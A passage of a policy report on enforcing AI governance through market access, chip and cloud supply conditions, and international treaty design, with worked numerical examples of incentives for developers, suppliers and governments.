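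This could change as more agents sign. DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* describes how shops must either block unknown agents and lose business or admit them and risk fraud. Suppose 100 unsigned agents visit a shop. Ninety are running errands for customers and earn the shop 1 each, and ten are fraudsters who cost it 5 each. The shop gains 40 by admitting them all. But once more than 40 of the honest agents sign, the unsigned honest agents bring in less than the 50 the fraudsters cost, so the shop does better by blocking every unsigned agent. The remaining honest agents then have to sign too.

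The platforms in the previous section had little to lose by ignoring marks on AI-generated images. A shop is a more reliable gatekeeper because it loses its own money to fraud.

Fraudsters can also create keys for free, so if a shop blocks one key after a fraud, the fraudster can return with another. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) notes that a signature proves identity but not intent. Signing therefore helps most when somebody vets operators before listing them, or when shops trust only keys with a long record of honest purchases.

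An honest operator may also have reason to hide its agents. If a website doesn't want them at all, a signature makes them easier to refuse. In 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over using an agent to reach customer data, according to a bulletin by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

### How filing works in China

A register can be compulsory and still have no gatekeeper. British government departments have had to record the algorithms they use since February 2024, but a department that fails to do so can still use the algorithm and faces no penalty. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, contrast this with China, where companies must register before they can offer AI services to the public. The process for a public chatbot or image generator is roughly as follows:

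1. The company registers its algorithm online, with its business licence, the name of a responsible person and a security self-assessment. This stage is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.
2. It then files the model with the local office of the internet regulator, the CAC. The documents include a further self-assessment, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
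3. It gives officials test accounts. They, or agencies working for them, try out the model, and the company may have to adjust it several times before they are satisfied.
4. The local office forwards the filing to the central regulator for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
5. The regulator issues a number and publishes a short entry. The full technical documents stay confidential.
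6. The company reports any later change to its filing within ten working days.

Lawyers gave Bit Wise conflicting accounts of some steps, particularly how much testing the local offices do themselves. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but this can take a long time. The average filing time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

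By 31 October 2026 companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that run on a filed model had completed a simpler local registration. Apps must prominently display the name and number of the model they use. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, so each grew by about 500 in ten months.

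A company that skips registration may be unable to launch, or may have to withdraw its service and pay a fine. Some app stores ask for a registration number before they list an app. According to Merits & Tree, the regulator announced in July 2026 that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of a campaign, though that figure covers rule-breaking in general, not only missing filings. Some local governments also pay companies to register. Pi and colleagues cite an offer in Shenzhen of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

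Foreign companies also comply if they want access to the Chinese market badly enough. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* notes that Apple Intelligence was among seven services for phones and other devices whose filings the regulator announced in July 2026.

Filing places considerable duties on developers, who must show how they avoid 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination and psychological harm to "violating core socialist values". Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials pay most attention to what the model says. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully check the technical documents they receive.

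China's register shows that access to a large market can persuade developers to accept a burdensome duty. But the Chinese government wants to control political content, so it gains directly by refusing a chatbot that produces political content it objects to. A government would find it much harder to refuse a popular product mainly to protect people in other countries.

The register also covers only what companies offer to the public. A company that trains a model for its own use doesn't need access to the market, so the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to file.

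### The European database

The EU's AI Act also makes registration a condition of sale, but for particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. The provider of such a high-risk system first checks it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Most providers can do this themselves. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Importers and distributors must check for the mark, so they help the authorities enforce the rules.

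One registration gives a provider access to the markets of all 27 EU member countries. A provider that decides its system belongs to a listed field but isn't high-risk must still register it, though with less information since the EU amended the Act in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Registration lets the authorities see which providers have exempted themselves.

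The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties by a year or more. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*. There is no European evidence yet on how many providers will register or how many will leave the market.

Systems already on sale when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their providers significantly change the design. This exemption is an awkward form of priority because it rewards developers for selling early rather than registering early.

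Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty that comes closer to a register of training runs. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Developers gain nothing from being the first to notify. They notify because they want to sell in Europe and avoid a fine.

### Certifying countries

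A single government can refuse products only in its own market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed joining many markets through an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. For example, they could license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers would have to submit their plans before training began.

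Certified countries would then refuse goods that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and other inputs to those countries. The FAA can similarly bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it finds that the country doesn't meet international safety standards.

The gatekeeper countries are themselves tempted to free ride, since each would usually rather let others refuse the cheap or powerful product. Trager and colleagues suggest making refusal a condition of certification, so that a country that keeps buying uncertified AI loses its own certificate and its access to the other markets. Governments normally need to act together to enforce a rule, but under this one they would need to act together to avoid enforcing it.

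This works only while enough valuable markets are members. Suppose membership costs a country 7, including the loss of products it has to refuse, and its companies earn 10 in the other members' markets. If a large market that provides 4 of that 10 leaves, the benefit falls to 6, less than the cost of membership, and the remaining countries do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key country could set off such a cascade.

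The threat of expulsion is also weakest against the countries that matter most. If the United States kept buying uncertified AI, the other members would have to give up American models to punish it, and many would probably look for an excuse not to. A small country with no AI industry would be easy to expel, but its absence would make little difference to safety.

### How costly can the duties be?

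The value of access limits the duties that a register can impose. Suppose a firm earns 100, of which 30 comes from markets that require registration. Registering costs 5, and the duties attached to it cost d. The firm keeps 95 − d if it stays on the register and 70 if it leaves, so it stays as long as the duties cost less than 25.

Whether the firm stays depends partly on whether it can confine the duties to those markets. A filter that blocks certain answers for local users might cost 3. A rule that delays every new model by six months would affect the firm's sales everywhere and might cost 40, so the firm would leave. Many of the most important safety measures also affect the firm everywhere, because training a model carefully for one country and carelessly for another would mean paying to train it twice.

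The limit rises as more markets require registration. If they provided 60 of the firm's 100, it would accept duties costing up to 55. It can also rise when a rival leaves. Suppose an equal rival withdraws and the firm takes over its customers, so that its earnings in these markets double from 30 to 60. The limit is again 55. Compatibility benefits shrink when others leave, but an access benefit can grow, which makes it harder for developers to defeat a register by walking out together. (The government may lose its nerve first, if its citizens end up with a single supplier.)

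All of this assumes that a firm's products leave the market when the firm does.

### Models that arrive without their makers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own computers. A model released this way can spread in a country where its developer has no office, sales contract or registration number.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models in this way, and some American companies use them because they are cheap and easy to customise. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive said the company was using Alibaba's Qwen. This shows that a model can spread in a country where its maker does little business, although the Chinese developers weren't evading registration, since no American law required it.

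Free, downloadable models weaken a register in two ways. Their makers may earn nothing in the market, so they wouldn't pay even the 5 to register, let alone accept further duties. The models also take customers from registered firms. If the firm in the example loses 12 of the 30 it earns in the market to free models, it will accept duties costing only up to 13, about half as much as before. Heavier duties also make the unregistered alternative more attractive.

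Governments can respond by regulating whoever offers the service. China's rules apply to public AI services even if a foreign developer built the model, so a Chinese company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model still has to go through the process. A narrower restriction would bar unregistered models only from government contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Both approaches rely on a local company that the government can find and that has something to lose.

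They don't reach a company that quietly uses a downloaded model for its own work, or a criminal who runs one at home. Delay also makes refusal more expensive, because each company that builds a product on an unregistered model would have to pay to replace it. That gives these companies a reason to oppose a ban.

A local company can carry out only some safety duties. It can filter a chatbot's answers, display the model's name and report incidents, but it can't test the model before training is complete, protect the weights from theft or withhold a dangerous model from release. The developer made those decisions before the company downloaded the model.

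## Do conditions on the supply of AI chips and cloud computing enforce themselves?

Although a developer can publish a model in a country where it has no office, it needs computing power to train one. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a developer either buys or rents from a cloud company. A supplier that can withhold those chips can influence decisions that control over market access doesn't affect, including how carefully a developer tests a model before training is complete.

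### Why suppliers have leverage

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory they need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) repeats an earlier paper's description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Inspectors can find a large data centre, suppliers can refuse to sell chips for it, and either can count the chips.

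Buyers also have to keep relying on their suppliers, because chips break down and new ones make old ones uneconomic within a few years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. A buyer that breaks its supplier's conditions risks losing its next delivery, repairs and software updates.

Chips that a buyer already has keep working, so a hardware supplier can only threaten to withhold future deliveries. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day.

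### Willing buyers and tempted sellers

Suppose an order of chips is worth 10 to a buyer, and its conditions reduce that value by 2. The best substitute is worth 5. The buyer gets 8 by accepting the conditions and 5 by refusing, so it accepts. It also has reason to follow the conditions if it will need another order next year and the seller is likely to notice a breach.

The seller has more reason to back out. Suppose two countries each fill one such order and earn 4 from it, and every order sold without conditions does harm worth 1.5 to each country. If both insist on the conditions, each ends with 4. If only one drops them, it wins both buyers and ends with 5, which is 8 from sales minus 3 for the harm. The other sells nothing, suffers the same harm and ends with −3. If both drop the conditions, each ends with 1. Each country does better by dropping them whatever the other does, but both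 end up worse off than if they had kept them, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma too.

A seller without competitors is in a stronger position, because its customers can't go elsewhere and it gains nothing by relaxing the conditions. But if the conditions rule out some customers altogether, the seller loses a sale worth 4 for each one. It would keep the money from those sales while most of the harm fell on others, so it has reason to lobby for permission to make them even if the harm is very large.

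### What suppliers asked for, and what they gave up

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, came closest to an open bargain in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI diffusion rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule gave each country a quota equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

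Under a similar scheme for trusted buyers, a company from outside the restricted countries could apply for approval to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS set these allowances one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need.

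Nobody found out whether governments would have accepted the bargain. In May 2025, the Trump administration scrapped the rule 48 hours before it would have taken effect and called its requirements "burdensome", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. American chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

The administration then negotiated with buyers separately. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements set by the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS. The Emirates had also agreed to a trade condition, promising to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. Both countries still need licences. A BIS rule of November 2026 restored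 the licence requirement for a group of countries that includes them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. The same rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

China was the largest forbidden customer, and in January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy there too. BIS had normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed it to consider applications case by case. An exporter has to certify that:

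- American customers won't have to wait longer for their orders;
- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample before export.

The first two conditions mainly protect American customers, and the others concern security. The laboratory confirms how fast the chips are, but nobody examines the models the buyer trains on them.

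The US government was soon tempted to approve more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter, who said that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). President Trump had said that the government would take 25% of such sales, which would come to $600 million for that quarter. Taking a share would give the government a financial reason to approve exports that it is supposed to restrict. In November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments, but didn't explain why.

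The American AI exports programme goes further in the same direction, because its purpose is to sell. The Commerce Department selected a first group of 33 packages put together by American companies, and opened applications for particular foreign deals on 30 November 2026, according to 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Federal help for these deals is conditional (EconoTimes, *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia*, 2026). Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, in which case the government would have used its leverage and gained nothing.

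If the sellers' problem is competition among themselves, they need an agreement with each other. Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, has many of the members such an agreement would need. More than 20 countries supported it by June 2026, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), including the Netherlands, home of ASML, one of the tightest bottlenecks in the chain. But the group doesn't commit its members to refuse supply to anybody. Its declaration that month favoured growth over restrictions, and its new platform, the Pax Pass, is meant to make it easier to move supply-chain goods between members.

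It is harder to get countries to agree to refuse supply. *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports continuing tension over the MATCH Act, an American bill to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. In a later declaration, the United States and nine partners promised to secure AI supply chains. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) says their commitments include a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but that it is unclear who will pay for the commitments or who will monitor them.

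All of these arrangements concern security or trade. None requires a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to delay a release, so they show how suppliers use their leverage but not whether buyers would accept safety requirements in return for chips.

### Smuggling, renting and substitution

A buyer whom suppliers refuse has three other ways to get computing power, and smuggling is the most direct. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records.

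Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). One suspected route is through Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

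Renting was simpler and, until recently, generally legal. In 2009 BIS decided that providing computing power over the internet didn't count as an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore use the same chip in another country. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta.

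BIS narrowed both routes in 2026. In May it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences to receive advanced chips, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The November rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion in those countries. The rule also requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers.

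BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of combined processing performance. The diffusion rule's quota of 790 million units was equivalent to about 50,000 chips, so the new limit is equivalent to about 760 of those chips. At 40% of their top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposals to regulate the largest models. The limit is therefore strict for a single site. However, Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model across those sites, but it could run many smaller experiments.

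A buyer can also turn to domestic chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Huawei may not meet that target, and its chips are slower than Nvidia's best. If the median smuggling estimate is right, smugglers brought China well over half as many chips in 2024 as Kessler said Huawei could make in 2025.

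Beijing has also limited what its companies can accept. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had American permission for up to 100,000 H200 chips each, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In the example above, the buyer accepted the seller's conditions because its substitute was worth only 5. A government that expects the substitute to be worth 9 in a few years may refuse those conditions now and give its own chipmakers the orders they need to improve.

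### Can a chip prove where it is?

Governments could deter smuggling if they knew where each chip was. One method of location checking works roughly like this:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

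A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless someone extracts its key. The method can't locate a chip that doesn't respond, which may have been smuggled, broken or switched off. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assesses whether such checks are workable and worth their cost.

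The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of its annual defence legislation, would require location checks on advanced chips. The American chip industry's trade association called this "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

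On 30 November Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of its products, so that BIS can audit them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that Huang was due to testify three days later.

An honest cloud company loses little by running the tool and needs more chips next year, so it will probably comply. Nvidia's incentive is weaker. A customer that resells chips to China pays the same price as any other, and Nvidia loses a sale each time it refuses one. Nvidia had offered Fleet Intelligence since December 2025 but made it compulsory only when a new law looked likely and Congress was asking questions. If that pressure eases, Nvidia will have less reason to look closely at the results.

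### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose giving cloud companies a role like that of banks, which have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments. The scheme would work broadly as follows:

1. Before renting out a very large amount of computing power, the cloud company verifies who the customer is.
2. It keeps records of how many chips the customer uses and for how long, much of which it already collects for billing.
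3. It looks for signs of a large training run, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks, without reading the customer's data.
4. It reports such runs to the government, and can suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

A cloud customer's bill alone shows roughly how much computation it could have done. About 29,000 H200-class chips, running for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, perform 10²⁶ operations. A customer that rented a tenth as many for the same time can't have trained a model requiring that many operations on those chips, whatever it says about its work.

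Unlike a chip seller, a cloud company can respond during a training run. This makes cloud computing better suited than a one-off hardware sale to continuing duties, such as regular safety tests.

Most customers would find an identity check a minor nuisance, but some would object to having their projects reported. As with text watermarks, no cloud company will want to be the first to introduce these measures if its customers can leave for a competitor. A law that binds all cloud companies removes this problem within one country, and the November rule partly solves it abroad because it applies to chips wherever they are. However, that rule only requires checks on who owns the customers, not on the safety of what they train.

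Customers can also divide a project among several cloud companies, so the companies or a regulator would have to compare records. The scheme has a more serious gap for the largest developers. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be verifying itself. An outside inspector would have to do the verification instead.

### Supply in return for restraint

So far, governments have mostly used their control over the chip supply to keep rivals behind. They could instead offer chips to countries that agree to limit dangerous AI development. The usual model for such a deal is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections, and in return they may trade in civilian nuclear technology.

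Nuclear suppliers faced the sellers' dilemma early. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common conditions. The group later made full international inspections a condition of supply. But in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, a large market and a useful partner, even though India had tested more weapons and never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

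AI chips are also harder to inspect than nuclear fuel. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%, so inspectors can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment. The same AI chips can train a weather model or a model that designs weapons. Counting chips shows only how much computing a country could do, so inspectors would need to see how it uses them.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare et al., 2025) distinguishes three things countries could share: resources for AI development (such as computing power and data), access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. Its reasons for sharing include economic development, greater technological independence for the recipients, and stronger partnerships on AI governance.

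The last two reasons conflict when the offer is meant to secure restraint. Chips give a country real independence, but the supplier can't take them back if the country breaks its promise. The supplier can withdraw cloud access to a model within minutes, though such access gives the country less independence. Payments fall in between, since a donor can stop future payments but can't recover past ones. Suppliers will therefore prefer to share access, while recipients have good reason to prefer chips.

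A country with no prospect of building a frontier model gives up very little by promising not to build one, though its promise might still be useful, for example if it stops a developer from moving there to escape regulation elsewhere. Restraint matters most from the United States and China. China is already trying to do without American chips. The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its supply, and in principle those two could require American developers to take on safety duties. But Taiwan is unlikely to do so because it relies on American military support.

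### How long will the leverage last?

Each refusal encourages the buyer to develop a substitute. In the earlier example, the buyer accepted conditions costing up to 5, the difference between an order worth 10 and a substitute worth 5. When the substitute is worth 9, the buyer will accept conditions costing no more than 1. Suppliers could then still require a common reporting format, but not long delays before a release.

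Better algorithms weaken the leverage even if nobody else learns to make chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days, would need an eighth as many chips in two years (about 3,700) and a sixty-fourth as many in four (about 460), running for the same time. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can rent more than 460 chips at one data centre.

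Governments can respond by lowering the thresholds in their rules. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for governments to review a treaty's threshold at least once a year, and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. But a lower threshold covers more developers, including many universities and small companies, and suppliers have to monitor smaller orders.

Recent evidence suggests that even the most capable models need less computing power than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If the median smuggling estimate for 2024 is right, a developer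 with all of that year's smuggled chips in one place could have carried out more than four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

Chips still matter, however. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to test new algorithms, carry out the final training run and serve customers. Companies with many chips can also use new algorithms to train still better models. A developer that loses its supply may therefore match last year's models quite cheaply but still fall behind the leaders.

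Suppliers' leverage should last longest over companies that want to stay at the frontier, because those companies always need more chips or cloud computing. It will fade sooner as a way to stop everyone else from getting a particular dangerous ability, such as help with designing a weapon. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. A supplier that judged compliance from such estimates could punish a developer that had stayed below the threshold.

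## What happens in theory and in experiments when a hard duty is tied to a useful scheme?

A chip supplier can make safety tests a condition of its next delivery, and companies that share incident alerts can send them only to companies that report incidents. Both would be linkage, which makes a benefit depend on a duty. Economists have studied linkage mostly for climate change, where governments could keep their markets fully open only to countries that cut emissions. Linking the two puts a working trade agreement at risk, so it makes sense only if countries won't take on costly duties without it.

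### Few mistakes in easy music

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars found that countries mostly keep their treaties, although nobody does much to punish those that don't. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administration, and social or economic changes that governments couldn't control, so they recommended technical and financial help, more openness about what each country was doing, and better ways to settle disputes. They distrusted sanctions, partly because only major powers can impose them alone.

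Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted most of these findings but not the advice. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music programmes have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

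The board member failed to measure the difficulty of the music. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call the equivalent "depth", meaning how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for 50–70% more nuclear weapons, so neither side needed much policing to keep it.

They also modelled two countries that each start with a 100% tariff and agree to reduce it. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a 5% reduction. As the reductions get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so longer punishments are needed, and even the threat of permanent punishment can't support a reduction of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the payoffs in the model, but world trade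 rules developed in the same direction. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, members used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objects.

Some breaches are hard to blame on vague wording. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, built under the naval treaty that the main powers agreed in Washington after the First World War, was 20% larger than announced.

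The weak point in this argument is that nobody can observe what countries would have done without a treaty. Around 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large missile cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so these agreements may have been shallower than they look. That may be right, but it lets them discount the best evidence against their view. They concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

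In *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, Zaelke and Higdon (2021) distinguish between a logic of consequences, in which governments weigh gains and losses, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they do what they think is proper. They argue that combining the two improves compliance more than relying on either alone.

A shallow treaty can also be the better choice, even though it limits how much each member does. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, a survey of economic models, explains that "modesty may pay" because a modest agreement can attract more members. For example, ten equal countries that each cut emissions by 20% reduce total emissions more than three that each cut them by 50%.

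### Staying out

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, thinks both sides of this debate overlook that complying with a treaty and joining it are separate problems. Even if every member always complied, a country could still avoid a hard duty by not joining.

Suppose five countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep 5 or spend it on a common benefit, such as a more stable climate. If a country spends its 5, every country, including itself, gains 2. The contributor therefore loses 3, while the other four gain a total of 8. Each country ends with 10 if all contribute and 5 if none does.

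Some of the countries then form a treaty whose members always do what is best for the group. In a treaty of three, every member contributes, because each 5 a member spends brings the group 6 in total. If one leaves, the other two stop contributing, since together they would get back only 4 for each 5 they spent. The leaver's payoff drops from 6 to 5, so nobody leaves. In a treaty of four, each member gets 8, but a member who leaves gets 11 because the other three continue to contribute. One member therefore leaves. With these payoffs, the treaty would have three members even if there were 200 countries.

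More countries will cooperate when they have less to gain from it. If each contribution brings every country 1.1 instead of 2, each member of a four-country treaty would get back only 4.4 for the 5 it spends. One departure would therefore end the treaty, so all five countries stay. But full cooperation then gives each country 5.5, only 0.5 more than no cooperation. Barrett proves a general version of this result and concludes that a treaty can hold all the world's countries to full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

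Barrett also argues that if a treaty deters countries from leaving, it deters them from cheating too, because the most harm a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left. Harstad points out that cheating, unlike leaving, can be secret. The other members will keep their promises until they notice, so compliance may be harder to secure than membership.

### Which treaties achieved their aims?

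A country can comply with a treaty that has no effect. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a 2022 review, by Hoffman and colleagues, of 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. In the review, treaties on trade and finance consistently made progress towards their aims, while those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect.

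Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference, which counts against the remedies that the Chayeses and their colleagues preferred. Surprisingly, the GATT was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more, possibly because repressive governments gained diplomatic credit for signing the convention and risked little by ignoring it.

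These are associations, and negotiators don't assign enforcement clauses at random. Governments may accept such clauses mainly where they already intend to comply. Some treaties may also work in ways that nobody has studied properly. Studies found larger effects when treaties were signed than after they came into legal force. This supports the view that norms matter, because the negotiations themselves may have changed how governments behaved.

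If one country raises tariffs against another, the victim can raise tariffs against that country alone, which helps to explain trade's record. But a country that restricts its emissions can't withhold the benefit from a single neighbour. This difference makes it tempting to enforce climate duties through trade.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tying a hard duty to a useful scheme. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) first estimates how little countries would do alone. A country that considers only its own interest will set a carbon price that covers only its own share of the damage. With ten equal countries, each would set a price one tenth as high as the efficient one. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price would be about 12% of the efficient one.

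The club's members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, which each could meet with a tax or tradable permits. They would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries as long as the carbon price was no more than $50 per ton.

The tariff is an external penalty, meaning it comes from a relationship unrelated to the original problem. Nordhaus gives the example of a country that responds to a breach of a whaling treaty with tariffs on imports. Without external penalties, members can respond to free riding only by doing less themselves.

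A successful club must produce something its members can share, and every member must be better off after paying dues. The club must be able to exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and no member should want to leave. A club built around an open file format for test results could not exclude outsiders, because anybody can use the format.

Few real cases fit the design closely. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* says that researchers often see environmental clubs as a promising theory without examples, and it looks for examples among existing agreements with trade provisions.

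Linkage can also weaken the agreement that supplies the benefit. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) shows that when a government treats trade and environmental policy as independent, linking them promotes cooperation on one at the expense of the other. Suppose a government would gain 10 by imposing a tariff but lose 10 by being shut out of foreign markets in response, which is just enough to deter it. If the same threat must also enforce an environmental duty that the government would save 4 by skipping, it can gain 14 by breaking both rules and still lose only 10. The negotiators then have to allow higher tariffs or ask for less environmental protection. A trade agreement can take on another duty without this loss only if its threat is already stronger than the trade rules require.

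### When linkage changes the game

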